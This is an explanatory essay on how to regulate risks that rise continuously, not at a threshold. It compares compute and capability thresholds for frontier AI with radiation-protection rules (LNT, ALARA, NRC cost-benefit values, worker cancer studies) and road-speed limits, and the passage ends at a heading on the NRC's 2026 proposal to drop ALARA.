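# Regulating AI risk that rises continuously rather than crossing a threshold

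## How danger can grow, and the kinds of rule that answer it

Most rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, take effect at a threshold. A developer owes little or nothing under the rule until its model crosses the threshold, and then must do more, such as run safety tests, report to a regulator or guard the model against theft. Some thresholds are based on the amount of computation used in training, and others on a specific capability of the model. These rules suit a danger that begins at the threshold. They work less well when danger rises gradually, because a model just below the threshold is then almost as dangerous as one just above it, and models further below carry some risk too.

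Regulators in older fields have dealt with gradual dangers for decades. In radiation protection, they assume that no dose is free of risk, and they combine legal limits with a duty to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. Whether danger from AI rises gradually is a disputed empirical question, but these older fields already provide terms for discussing it.

### Hazard, risk and severity

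The British product-safety regulator OPSS adopted a definition of a hazard in 2021 as "a potential source of harm". Severity is how bad the harm would be. Risk combines the level of the hazard with the probability that it will cause harm. *Hazard and Risk*, from the Irish workplace-safety regulator HSA, gives the example of water on a floor, which is a slipping hazard. If someone puts a barrier around the spill, the hazard remains but the risk falls, because people can no longer walk there. Similarly, an AI model that could help someone build a weapon is the same hazard on a locked server as on a public website, but the risk is very different.

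The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths has the same expected harm as one certain death, though few people would treat the two alike.

A dose-response curve relates the amount of a hazard to the harm people should expect from it. The term comes from toxicology. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses it for the step of a risk assessment that links the likelihood and severity of health effects to the amount and conditions of exposure. The "dose" can also be something other than a chemical, such as the speed of a car or, with more difficulty, the capability of an AI model.

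### Four shapes of curve

When a danger has a true threshold, doses below it do no harm. Toxicologists usually assume this is the case for poisons that do not cause cancer, because they reason that the body can clear a small enough dose or repair the damage it does. A regulator who can find the threshold has an obvious place to set the limit.

When harm rises in a straight line from zero, halving the dose halves the harm, and only a dose of zero is safe. The linear no-threshold model (LNT) of radiation risk has this shape. Regulators have treated cancer-causing chemicals similarly. LibreTexts' *Dose Response Assessment* explains that assessors generally assume carcinogens have no threshold and use mathematical models to estimate the risk at very low doses.

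On an accelerating curve, each equal increase in dose adds more harm than the one before. Road speed is an example. According to the International Transport Forum's *Speed and Crash Risk* (2018), a 1% rise in average speed leads to about 2% more injury crashes and 4% more fatal ones. The Forum checked this against eleven changes in speed limits or camera enforcement across ten countries. The size of the effect varied considerably, but neither crashes nor casualties fell in any case where average speed rose.

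An S-curve starts out shallow, steepens in the middle and levels off near the top. A pedestrian's risk of dying when hit by a car follows this pattern as impact speed rises, since it starts near zero and cannot pass 100%. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), which used data from American crashes in the 1990s, estimated the risk of death at 10% for an impact at 24 miles per hour, 50% at 41 and 90% at 55. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), an analysis of 202 crashes by the IIHS, an insurer-funded American institute, found a risk of 1% at 20 miles per hour, 19% at 35 and more than 80% at 50. The two studies agree more closely on the shape of the curve than on the exact numbers.

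The lower half of an S-curve looks just like an accelerating curve, so an observer who has seen only that half cannot tell whether the harm will level off soon, or ever. The steeper the middle of the S-curve, the more it resembles a true threshold. If the middle is very steep, a regulator loses little by drawing one line where the steep part begins, even though the risk below that line is above zero.

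### Five kinds of rule

A trigger is a line that people may cross, but they take on new obligations if they do. A limit is a line that nobody may cross. Most legal lines for AI are triggers, so a developer may train a model above the line but must then meet extra requirements.

A graded approach uses several triggers, each bringing stricter measures than the one before. The European Union's AI Act broadly takes this form, sorting AI systems into four tiers that range from minimal risk, with almost no obligations, to unacceptable risk, where a ban acts as a limit.

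A continuous duty applies at every level of risk and requires more as the risk grows. For example, a driver doing 45 in thick fog can break the law by driving without due care, even if the speed limit is 50. The radiation rule "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) is also a continuous duty that applies below a legal limit.

Under a pricing rule, firms pay for each unit of harm or risk they create, as they pay an emissions tax on each tonne. Each firm, rather than the regulator, decides how far to cut, and it keeps cutting for as long as that costs less than paying. To set the price, the regulator must be able to count the units and put a value on each, whereas a continuous duty requires someone to judge, case by case, what was reasonable.

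The legal scholar Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, calls a legal relationship "smooth" if a gradual change in conduct leads to a gradual change in the consequence, and "bumpy" if a gradual change in conduct sometimes has no effect and sometimes a dramatic one. Prices and continuous duties are smooth, triggers and limits are bumpy, and a graded approach replaces one large bump with several smaller ones. Kolber's main worry about bumpy rules is that putting one slightly in the wrong place gives some people wildly wrong outcomes, while the same mistake with a smooth rule makes outcomes only slightly wrong. Most of his examples come from criminal law, where a small difference in how reckless a jury thinks a driver was can separate manslaughter from murder, and perhaps add decades in prison.

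### Lines that nature did not draw

A fixed limit can still make sense when risk rises smoothly, as it does with driving speed. In 2017 the general motorway limit was 100 kilometres per hour in Japan, 130 in France and 140 in Poland, while Germany only recommended a maximum of 130. Differences in human bodies don't explain this variation. According to the International Transport Forum, politicians and planners weigh safety against mobility, and sometimes accept higher motorway limits to please voters.

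Even a limit based on the physics of injury depends on a choice about how much risk to accept. IIHS researchers cite a common benchmark that counts a crash speed as safe if the risk of serious injury is 10% or less, and in their data the risk reached 10% at about 15 miles per hour. The risk curve has no jump or bend at 10%, so a benchmark of 5% would have been just as scientific and would have given a lower speed.

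Ages of majority work in the same way, and the U.S. Supreme Court explained the reasoning in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), which barred the death penalty for anyone under 18 at the time of the crime. The Court conceded that the qualities of youth do not vanish at 18, and that some people under 18 are already more mature than some adults will ever be. It drew the line anyway because the alternative was to let juries weigh each defendant's maturity. It thought juries would do this badly, because the brutality of a crime might overwhelm the evidence about the defendant's youth, and because even expert psychologists struggle to tell passing immaturity from a settled character.

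Probably the best argument for lines in general is that even a line everyone knows to be somewhat arbitrary can produce fewer errors than case-by-case judgment, if the judgment is poor enough. A line is also easy to apply, and people can tell in advance which side they are on. How well it works still depends on where it is drawn, and Kolber argues that lawmakers can place a line sensibly only if they know its purpose, or at least what would follow from putting it in one place rather than another. Lawmakers have decades of crash data to help them set speed limits, but much less evidence to help them write AI rules.

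### What AI rules measure

AI rules use three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold triggers a rule when training a model takes a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A capability threshold triggers a rule when a model can do a particular thing, such as give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. A risk threshold states a probability and a severity of harm directly.

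The public cares about risk; compute and capability are stand-ins for it. Compute stands in for capability because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Capability stands in for risk because a model can hardly help with a pathogen it knows nothing about. Each substitution makes measurement easier but loses some information.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, points out that better algorithms let developers build risky systems with less computation than before. A compute threshold can therefore miss a small, dangerous model, and it can also overload evaluators with large, harmless ones. The Forum concludes that compute is at best a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

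A capability threshold doesn't account for who uses a model after release, what they use it for, or which safeguards are in place. Road speed is a similarly incomplete measure of danger because it leaves out the type of vehicle. IIHS researchers found that at 27 miles per hour, a typical car had a 30% chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian it hit, while a typical pickup truck, with its higher front end, had a 62% chance.

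Regulators could instead limit risk itself, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration asks that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can estimate such a figure because they have long records and know how aircraft fail. AI developers have few past incidents to count, and a general-purpose model can cause harm by routes that nobody has listed. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* records that when experts from the nuclear, aviation and AI fields discussed this at the AI Action Summit in 2025, some objected that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. The nuclear example shows that a new industry can choose a numerical target, but a regulator also needs a risk estimate good enough to compare with it.

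In principle, a regulator could decide how much risk is tolerable, estimate how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and set the trigger at the capability where risk would exceed the tolerable level. Several participants at the same meeting found it hard to translate risk into capability in this way, and the OECD notes that uncertainty about how to do it has led to different ways of setting thresholds.

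Companies' frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on how they test for and limit catastrophic risk, mostly use capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum calls these thresholds an effective compromise. That judgment comes from the industry that wrote the frameworks, but the reasoning is sound because capability is a better indicator of risk than compute is, and evaluators can at least test for it.

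### Seven models and one line

A toy example shows how much the shape of the risk curve matters. Suppose a developer releases seven models, each riskier than the last, and a rule applies only from the seventh onwards. The example measures risk in arbitrary units of expected harm and assumes that the models' risks add up.

Suppose a rule covers only the last of seven models. If risk starts at 1 unit and doubles from each model to the next, the seventh carries 64 units and the other six carry 63 together, so the rule covers about half of the total risk. If risk instead rises in equal steps from 1 unit to 7, the first six carry 21 units together, and the rule covers only a quarter of the total. The table shows other patterns of growth, with invented numbers.

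| How risk grows | Risk of models 1 to 7 | Models 1 to 6 together | Model 7 | Share of risk below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True threshold at model 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 64 | 0 | 64 | 0% |
| Tenfold each time | 1, 10, 100 … 1,000,000 | 111,111 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| Doubling | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 63 | 64 | 50% |
| S-curve | 1, 4, 16, 40, 64, 76, 79 | 201 | 79 | 72% |
| Equal steps | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 21 | 7 | 75% |

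A single high threshold misses less of the risk when risk multiplies faster. It misses most of the risk on the S-curve only because it sits above the curve's steep part. If the rule started at the fourth model instead, the share of risk below the threshold would drop from 72% to under 8%.

Equal steps also make the line look unfair, because the sixth model, with 6 units of risk, is exempt from the rule, while the seventh, with 7, is fully subject to it. Under doubling, the seventh is at least twice as risky as the sixth.

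The example makes the line look more effective than it would be, because it has only one model at each level. Many more developers can afford a small model than a large one. Suppose that risk per model still doubles with each level up, but the number of models doubles with each level down, from one at the top to 64 at the bottom. Each level then carries 64 units of risk, and the six levels below the line carry 384 in total. But to cover all of this risk, a regulator would have to supervise 127 models instead of one, and most of them would carry very little risk each.

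Whether a risk curve bends up or down also depends partly on what the regulator puts on the horizontal axis. Risk that doubles with each release rises faster and faster on a chart of releases. If each release also took ten times the computation of the last, the same risk would flatten out on a chart of compute, because ten times the compute would only double the risk. A true threshold remains a threshold on either chart.

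If AI danger had a true threshold, regulators would need to find it and draw the line there. Regulation is harder if danger rises continuously, because no point on the curve stands out as the place to draw a line. Nobody knows the curve's exact shape either, and regulators can observe it only indirectly.

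## Radiation protection: no dose assumed safe, and a duty to keep lowering exposure

Radiation regulators also know only part of the dose-response curve. They know fairly well what large doses do to people. But most exposed workers, and nearly all members of the public, receive small doses, and any cancers these cause are too few to distinguish from the cancers people get anyway. In response, regulators have gradually adopted the linear no-threshold model (LNT) for cancer since the 1950s, and they now base both their dose limits and ALARA on it.

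The gray (Gy) measures how much radiation energy a kilogram of tissue absorbs. The sievert (Sv) adjusts that amount for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches, so that equal numbers of sieverts mean roughly equal risk. For gamma rays and X-rays over the whole body, the two values are about the same. A sievert is a very large dose, so regulators mostly use millisieverts (mSv), which are thousandths of a sievert. Americans still use the rem, which equals 10 mSv.

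### From a tolerable dose to no safe dose

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is a charity that a congress of radiologists set up in 1928. It has no legal power, but virtually all national regulations and international standards build on its recommendations. Its first recommendations protected medical staff by restricting the hours they worked with radiation. ICRP now estimates that staff who kept to those hours could still have received about 1,000 mSv a year, fifty times the limit it recommends today.

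Radiation protection first aimed to prevent injuries such as burns, which appear only above a certain dose. Once physicists could measure doses, the commission issued recommendations in 1934 which implied that people could safely tolerate roughly 200 mSv a year. In 1951 it proposed a limit of about 3 mSv a week, or about 150 mSv a year. Specialists called such a level a "tolerance dose" because they supposed that the body could cope with anything below it.

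By 1954 that belief had weakened. American radiologists were developing more cancers than expected, and the first signs of extra leukaemia had appeared among survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Neither finding proved that small doses cause cancer, and ICRP accepted that nobody could show whether a threshold existed. It advised people to make every effort to reduce exposure "to the lowest possible level".

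Taken literally, that advice would have required every X-ray department to close. ICRP softened it in stages, to "as low as practicable" in 1959, "as low as readily achievable" in 1966 and "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) in 1973. The 1973 wording included economic and social considerations. The change from "possible" to "reasonably achievable" took nearly twenty years, and critics of ALARA argue that practice has since moved back toward "as low as possible".

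The limits fell over the same period. In 1956 ICRP set limits equivalent to 50 mSv a year for workers and 5 mSv for the public. In 1977 it quantified the cancer risk for the first time and organised its advice around the three principles it still uses. According to *Radiation Protection* (2014), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notice about possible rule changes, the 1977 recommendations also dropped the concept of a tolerance dose. ICRP cut the public limit to 1 mSv in 1985. In 1990 it cut the limit for workers to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, after new data on the bomb survivors had raised its estimate of the risk.

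US rules have lagged behind ICRP's recommendations. The Atomic Energy Commission issued the first set in 1957, and its successor, the NRC, did not rewrite them around ICRP's 1977 system until 1991. ICRP's lower limit for workers came out too late for that revision. The NRC's *Options to Revise Radiation Protection Regulations and Guidance* records that in December 2012 the commissioners rejected their staff's proposal to begin work on a 20 mSv limit and asked for better guidance on ALARA instead. The US limit therefore stayed at 50 mSv, even though the NRC and ICRP had looked at much the same science.

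### Why a burn has a threshold and cancer may not

Radiation burns skin only if it kills or disables many skin cells. Tissue can cope with losing a few, so a dose below a certain threshold causes no injury, and above that threshold a larger dose causes a worse one. Regulators also treat cataracts, a clouding of the eye's lens, as an injury with a threshold. ICRP judges that no tissue loses function to a clinically relevant degree below about 100 mGy, whether the dose comes all at once or builds up over a year.

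Even these thresholds are partly conventions. ICRP sets them at the dose that injures about 1% of the people who receive it, so each threshold is a point near the bottom of a very steep S-curve. They can also change. ICRP kept its limit for the eye in 2007 but warned that it might have to revise it in light of new data, and in 2014 the NRC was still asking whether to lower its own.

Cancer, by contrast, can start from a single cell. Radiation can cause complicated breaks in both strands of a cell's DNA, which the cell struggles to repair correctly, and the resulting mutation may contribute to a tumour years later. A larger dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe. If one damaged cell is enough, even the smallest dose carries some chance of cancer, and at low doses that chance should rise in proportion to the number of cells hit.

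Two biological effects could make the linear no-threshold (LNT) model inaccurate at low doses. Cells that have received a little radiation sometimes become more resistant to the next dose, which would make small doses less dangerous than the model predicts. Irradiated cells can also affect neighbours that the radiation missed, which might make small doses more dangerous. ICRP considered both effects and found the evidence too uncertain to act on, while the French academies looked at similar evidence in 2005 and argued for a practical threshold. ICRP calls LNT scientifically plausible and prudent, but doubts that anyone will ever find data that verify it unambiguously.

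A straight-line relationship between dose and risk also makes regulation much simpler. An extra millisievert adds the same risk for someone who has already received 2 mSv as for someone who has received 20, so a regulator can judge each source of radiation separately and add up the doses. If the relationship were curved, the harm from a leaking pipe would depend on how much radiation the same people had received from other sources.

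The slope of the line also depends on judgment, because most of the evidence comes from high doses that people received quickly. ICRP halves the risk per sievert when it applies this evidence to low doses, because radiation tends to do less harm per unit of dose to cells and laboratory animals when the dose is small or spread out over time. It describes the factor of 2 as a broad whole-number judgment. An American scientific committee chose 1.5 in 2006.

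### Justification, optimisation and dose limits

ICRP first asks whether an activity should expose anyone to radiation at all. Under its principle of justification, an activity must do more good than harm, counting all its effects, not only the radiation. This rules out, almost without discussion, putting radioactive material in toys, cosmetics or jewellery. The principle doesn't require the activity to be the best option, so a radiation regulator need not decide whether a reactor is better than a wind farm.

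Optimisation is ICRP's name for the duty that Americans call ALARA. Whoever runs a source of radiation must keep people's doses, the number of people exposed and the likelihood of accidental exposure as low as reasonably achievable. Managers list ways to protect people, compare what each would cost and achieve, choose the best, and repeat the process when technology or circumstances change.

Dose limits then cap the total dose a person may receive from all regulated sources. They don't apply to patients, because a doctor has to weigh the dose against the medical benefit. Emergencies have looser reference levels of up to 100 mSv, and ICRP accepts higher doses only in extreme cases, such as saving lives.

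Optimisation needs a separate limit on individual dose because it is mostly based on the total dose across all workers. Suppose a plant could repair a valve with one specialist, who would receive 60 mSv, or with five less practised workers, who would receive 15 mSv each. Using the specialist gives a lower total dose, 60 against 75, and so fewer expected cancers under LNT, but it places the whole risk on one person. Both the American limit and ICRP's rule that nobody should exceed 50 mSv in a single year forbid it.

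ICRP adds a lower ceiling for each source, called a dose constraint. Planners reject designs that would exceed the constraint and then optimise among the rest. If a plant later exceeds it, managers should find out why, but they have not necessarily broken a rule. ICRP stresses that a constraint does not separate safe doses from dangerous ones, and that meeting it is not enough if a plant could reasonably reduce doses further.

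ICRP declines to name a dose at which the duty to optimise ends. But it says that "optimisation of protection is not minimisation of dose", and that the best option may not be the one with the lowest dose. It also lets regulators exempt a source from some or all of the rules when controlling it would take excessive effort for the risk. In practice, the duty therefore often has a lower limit, which each country sets for itself.

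### From dose to deaths

ICRP sets standards using a rounded figure of 5% per sievert for the risk of fatal cancer. A worker who receives 20 mSv in a year takes on an extra risk of 0.02 × 5%, or one in a thousand. The extra risk is one in 400 at the American limit of 50 mSv, and one in 20,000 for a member of the public who receives 1 mSv.

Under LNT, multiplying these individual risks by the number of people exposed gives the predicted number of deaths. If 100,000 people each receive 100 mSv, their collective dose is 10,000 person-sieverts, and at 5% per sievert the model predicts 500 deaths. It predicts the same number if 100 million people each receive 0.1 mSv, because the collective dose is still 10,000 person-sieverts.

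Researchers could hope to detect the 500 extra deaths only in the smaller group. Suppose a quarter of people die of cancer anyway. Among 100,000 people, that means 25,000 deaths, and chance would typically shift the total by about 140, so 500 extra deaths would stand out if there were a good comparison group. Among 100 million people, it means 25 million deaths, and chance would typically shift the total by more than 4,000, so nobody could tell from the death records whether the small doses had caused 500 extra deaths or none.

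ICRP considers the second calculation, working out cancer deaths from trivial doses to large numbers of people, inappropriate because the effect of such doses is so uncertain. It adds that a single total doesn't show who receives the dose, where or when. But it endorses collective dose for comparing ways to protect people, especially at work, and ICRP (2021) again called it a valuable tool for this purpose. The distinction is reasonable, since a planner choosing between two shields has to assume something about low doses and can use LNT without predicting how many people will die. However, the planner's comparison will still be wrong if LNT is wrong at low doses.

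### The price of a person-rem

"Reasonable" is vague until someone sets a value on an avoided dose. The NRC puts a dollar value on each person-rem avoided, which is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people.

The regulator first considered what dollar value to place on each person-rem of radiation dose avoided in 1974, at hearings on routine releases from nuclear plants. Published studies gave values from $10 to $980. The commission found no consensus and adopted $1,000 as an interim value. It raised the figure to $2,000 in 1995 and to $5,200 (in 2014 dollars) in 2022.

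The current figure comes from multiplying two numbers. One is the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $900 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. The NRC uses $9.0 million, the average of the values used by the US environmental and transport agencies. The other number is the risk of fatal cancer per rem, for which it uses the Environmental Protection Agency's estimate of 5.8 in 10,000:

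$9,000,000 × 0.00058 = $5,220, or about $5,200 per person-rem.

Suppose a plant could install shielding for $100,000. The shielding would fail the test if it averted 10 person-rem over its life, a benefit worth $52,000, and pass if it averted 25 person-rem, a benefit worth $130,000. The break-even point is about 19 person-rem. Both numbers used to calculate the dollar value per person-rem are uncertain, so the NRC tells its analysts to also try values 50% lower and higher.

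| Value of a person-rem | Benefit of averting 10 person-rem | Benefit of averting 25 person-rem |
|---|---|---|
| $2,600 (low) | $26,000 | $65,000 |
| $5,200 (best estimate) | $52,000 | $130,000 |
| $7,800 (high) | $78,000 | $195,000 |

Shielding that averts 10 person-rem fails the test at all three values. Shielding that averts 25 person-rem passes at the best estimate but fails at the low one, so the decision depends on a number that nobody knows very precisely. The test still rules out a lot of spending. At $5,200 per person-rem, spending $1 million to avert 10 person-rem would be about nineteen times too much.

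This method uses the kind of multiplication that ICRP treats with caution. The NRC says its figure is for populations whose low doses add up to a calculated number of extra cancers. The 100 million people with 0.1 mSv each have a collective dose of a million person-rem. Avoiding that dose is worth $5.2 billion at the NRC's figure, but a critic who thinks such doses are harmless would value it at nothing.

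The price is also only a guide to the NRC's decisions. The regulation on routine releases from reactors still uses the $1,000 figure from 1975, unadjusted for inflation. Inside plants, managers often use values above $5,200 when they plan work, because a skilled worker who has used up a dose allowance is hard to replace. The NRC accepts this as a valid business reason. Plants therefore spend some of their dose-reduction money mainly to keep skilled workers available rather than to prevent cancer.

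### What the studies of low doses show

The slope of the line comes mainly from the Life Span Study, which has followed survivors of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki since 1950. Researchers estimated each survivor's dose and compared cancer rates between people with higher and lower doses. *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation*, a review of this work, gives an excess relative risk of 0.42 per gray for deaths from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and related tissues). A person who received 1 Gy at age 30 is therefore 42% more likely than an unexposed person to die of such a cancer at age 70. The 42% is an increase relative to a person's existing risk, whereas ICRP's 5% per sievert is an absolute lifetime risk.

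The survivors' data fit a straight line reasonably well over the whole dose range, but the evidence is limited at low doses. *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden* notes that one analysis found a statistically significant rise in solid cancers among women at 125 to 175 mGy but not at lower doses, and no significant rise among men below 300 mGy. More recent analyses suggest that the curve may bend upwards, which would make small doses less harmful per unit than large ones. Researchers have not explained the bend.

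The survivors are also an unusual group on which to base rules for a power station. They received their dose all at once, and the bombing had killed many frailer people. Conscription had already taken many healthy adults out of both cities.

Nuclear workers are a better match. The INWORKS study (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023, *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*) followed 309,932 people in France, Britain and the United States who had worn radiation badges at work. It followed them for about 35 years on average and counted 28,089 deaths from solid cancer. It compared workers of the same country, age, sex, birth period and social class who had received different doses, and ignored the most recent ten years of exposure because cancers take time to develop.

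The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval from 27% to 77%. The workers' average cumulative dose was about 18 mGy (0.018 gray), which implies an increase of about 1% at this rate. The study needed hundreds of thousands of people to detect an effect that small.

Because the sample was so large, the researchers could repeat the analysis using low doses alone.

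| Cumulative doses included | Rise in solid-cancer death rate per Gy | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| 0–200 mGy | 97% | 55% to 139% |
| 0–100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| 0–50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| 0–20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

These results are hard to reconcile with a threshold at 100 mGy, since the risk already rises below 50 mGy. If anything, the line is steeper at low doses than over the full range, whereas researchers suspect that the survivors' line is shallower at low doses. The interval in the last row, however, is too wide to be of much use, because it is compatible with both no risk and several times the risk that LNT implies. The annual doses that the public receives from nuclear plants are well within that row's dose range.

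Smoking could have biased the estimate, and the researchers had no record of who smoked, so they checked for its effect indirectly. Leaving out lung cancer lowered the estimate only from 52% to 46%. Chronic lung disease, which smoking causes but low doses of radiation are not known to cause, showed little link with dose. Smoking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though it could explain part of it.

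Errors in old dose records are harder to dismiss. Among workers hired before 1958, when badges were cruder, the rise was 20% per gray and could have been zero. Among those hired from 1958 onwards, it was 122%. Better measurement may explain the gap, but the two groups also differ in other ways, such as the time since exposure. The estimate was also lower among workers whom plants had flagged for radioactive material inside the body, and this much variation between subgroups means the slope is not precise.

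Other studies of workers mostly find that risk rises with dose, though how steeply is uncertain. In *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018) found that deaths from cancers other than leukaemia rose by 28% per sievert among 167,003 British radiation workers. Many of the same people are in INWORKS, so this isn't independent confirmation. At Mayak, a Soviet plutonium complex with much higher doses and poor early records, researchers found an increase in risk per unit of dose three to four times lower than in INWORKS.

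In its summary, *INWORKS*, the Canadian regulator CNSC compares the 52% with 44% in the latest analysis of the bomb survivors, finds the two statistically compatible, and sees no need for immediate changes. But the agreement bears on ICRP's decision to halve its estimate of the risk at low doses. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that workers who received their dose slowly had less risk per unit of dose than the survivors. The American risk estimate includes a similar reduction, by a factor of 1.5, and removing it would raise the value of a person-rem from $5,200 to about $7,800. ICRP plans to publish its next general recommendations in the early 2030s.

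Together, the studies make a threshold near 100 mGy look unlikely. They cannot show what happens at 1 mSv, and larger studies of the same kind probably won't either.

### Did doses fall?

ICRP credits optimisation with substantial reductions in the doses of workers and the public over several decades, but it gives no figures. Richardson and colleagues cite a US trend in which the average annual dose of radiation workers stayed roughly constant between 1985 and 2006, although the NRC wrote ICRP's system into its rules in the middle of that period. The national average is therefore no evidence that ALARA worked, but it doesn't prove that ALARA failed either, because an average over all radiation workers can hide a fall in one industry and a rise in another.

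The level of the doses is more striking than the trend. American workers in INWORKS, who came mainly from weapons and research sites and a naval shipyard, had an average recorded career dose of 16.8 mGy, about a third of what the US limit allows in a single year. The limit alone can't explain doses so far below it. ALARA may be part of the reason, but many jobs involve little radiation, and plants have their own reasons to conserve workers' allowances. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare similar plants with and without the ALARA duty.

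### The case that "reasonable" becomes "possible"

Critics of ALARA object mainly to how people apply it. The duty never ends, and ICRP describes optimisation as a frame of mind in which people always ask whether they have done their best. A safety manager who refuses to pay for one more shield may have to defend the decision to an inspector, but one who pays is unlikely to get into trouble. Each added protection can look reasonable alone, but together they can take a plant close to the lowest dose it could achieve, at a total cost that nobody would have approved all at once.

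American law may encourage this. It defines ALARA as making every reasonable effort to keep doses as far below the limits "as is practical", which sounds closer to minimising dose than ICRP's wording does. The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that supports nuclear power, argues in *Drawing the Line* that the NRC should redefine the duty as optimisation, so that plants stop spending money to reduce exposures that are already negligible. It argues that this spending makes nuclear power less competitive and discourages new reactor designs. It also recommends that regulators compare radiation with other risks, including pollution from fossil fuels. If the cost of averting tiny doses leads a country to burn more coal, the rule could cause more deaths than it prevents.

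The same paper accepts that LNT will probably remain in use. It describes the model as a deliberately conservative policy choice rather than a proven fact, but argues that fighting to replace it would be disruptive and still wouldn't settle the science.

Defenders agree that adopting LNT is a choice. The CNSC calls it a conservative way to allow for uncertainty about low doses. If a regulator wrongly assumes a threshold, people will die and the deaths will never show up in the statistics, whereas wrongly assuming LNT will waste money. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't determine how much spending is justified.

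Defenders have a stronger reply on cost, because the test already includes it. Under the American definition, plants must weigh the economics of an improvement against its benefits to health. At $5,200 per person-rem, averting 1 mSv to one worker justifies spending at most $520, so a plant that spends $50,000 on it has spent far more than the calculation supports. The critics' examples of waste would then be failures to apply ALARA rather than results of it.

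This reply works only if inspectors and managers use the number. The NRC has had several values in use, and its 1993 guidance to facilities that handle radioactive materials recommends $1,000 but acknowledges that a wide range of values could be justified. A manager who wants to stop spending therefore has no single official figure to cite. The critics seem right that a duty to be reasonable needs a stopping point people can rely on, and one consistently applied price would provide it without giving up LNT.

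The Breakthrough Institute proposes to exempt doses below 1 mSv from ALARA and other requirements, on the grounds that natural background radiation varies by about that much from place to place. This is milder than the 2026 US proposal, which would drop ALARA altogether but keep the dose model. Even so, 1 mSv a year is the current US limit for the public, so plants that kept public doses below today's limit would have no duty to reduce them further.

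Exempting trivial doses saves the cost of analysing them, but it also gives up cheap reductions in exposure. Suppose a plant exposes 1,000 neighbours to 0.5 mSv each in a year. The collective dose is 50 person-rem, valued at $260,000 using the NRC's figure. ALARA would require the plant to fit a $20,000 filter that removed most of that dose, but under the exemption the plant could leave it out.

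## The US proposal of 2026 to drop the duty and keep the dose model

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its regulations but keep LNT and the main dose limits. Below those limits, nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories would instead follow a graded approach, taking set precautions as doses pass set levels.

The rule was still a proposal in late August, when Brumfiel (2026) reported on it in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. The public comment period closed on 31 August. In July, the NRC expected to finish the rule "in the coming months", according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026). The final text may differ from the July version.

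### The order behind the proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. It set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050 and required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. It also directed the agency to reconsider LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate" radiation limits. A determinate limit is a fixed number, and a rule made up only of such limits would require nothing more of a plant that stayed below them.

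The Energy Department, which has its own radiation rules, acted before the NRC. It dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, partly to reduce "economic and operational burdens", according to the law firm Pillsbury. Six months earlier, an Idaho National Laboratory report had proposed both ending ALARA and raising the dose limits for workers and the public, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. The NRC did not take up the higher limits.

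The NRC had turned down similar requests in 2021. Three petitions, received in 2015, had asked it to abandon LNT. They relied heavily on hormesis, the idea that small doses of radiation are good for people, and the NRC refused them because it found no compelling evidence for hormesis. It also kept ALARA, explaining that a plant complies by taking reasonable measures and need not reach the lowest possible dose. In 2026 it still thought this reading was correct, but it no longer believed that the industry and inspectors were following it.

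### Why the NRC would not declare a safe dose

The simplest determinate rule would be what the NRC calls "go/no-go", under which inspectors would check little except that doses were below the limit. That works for skin burns, which have a threshold. For cancer, the NRC found no scientific consensus that a threshold exists. It repeated its staff's 2012 argument that a threshold would require either perfect DNA repair at low doses or a single track of radiation being unable to do harm, both of which the staff thought unlikely.

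The agency also cited a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies, which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv. The limit for workers is 50 mSv a year, so a worker could pass such a threshold within three months and still be within the law. A go/no-go limit that marked a safe dose would have to be much stricter.

Even the established thresholds have become less certain. Some research suggests that the risk of cataracts, like that of cancer, may depend on dose without a clear threshold. The NRC proposes to stop citing cataracts in its regulations as an example of an injury with a threshold.

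The NRC kept the linear model mainly because it had no replacement. Mike Franovich, its research director, told a public meeting in August that the national advisory council on radiation protection could not yet recommend one, according to Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). The NRC does list reasons to doubt the model at very low doses: cells repair damage and adapt to radiation, and the margin of error on the estimated risk includes zero.

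To resolve the tension, the proposal would keep what it calls the linear dose-response model but drop LNT's "emphasis on the lack of a threshold". This is hard to follow, because a straight line that starts at zero has no threshold. The proposed regulations also still define cancer as an effect whose probability depends on dose "without threshold, for radiation protection purposes".

### Why the NRC would not just clarify ALARA

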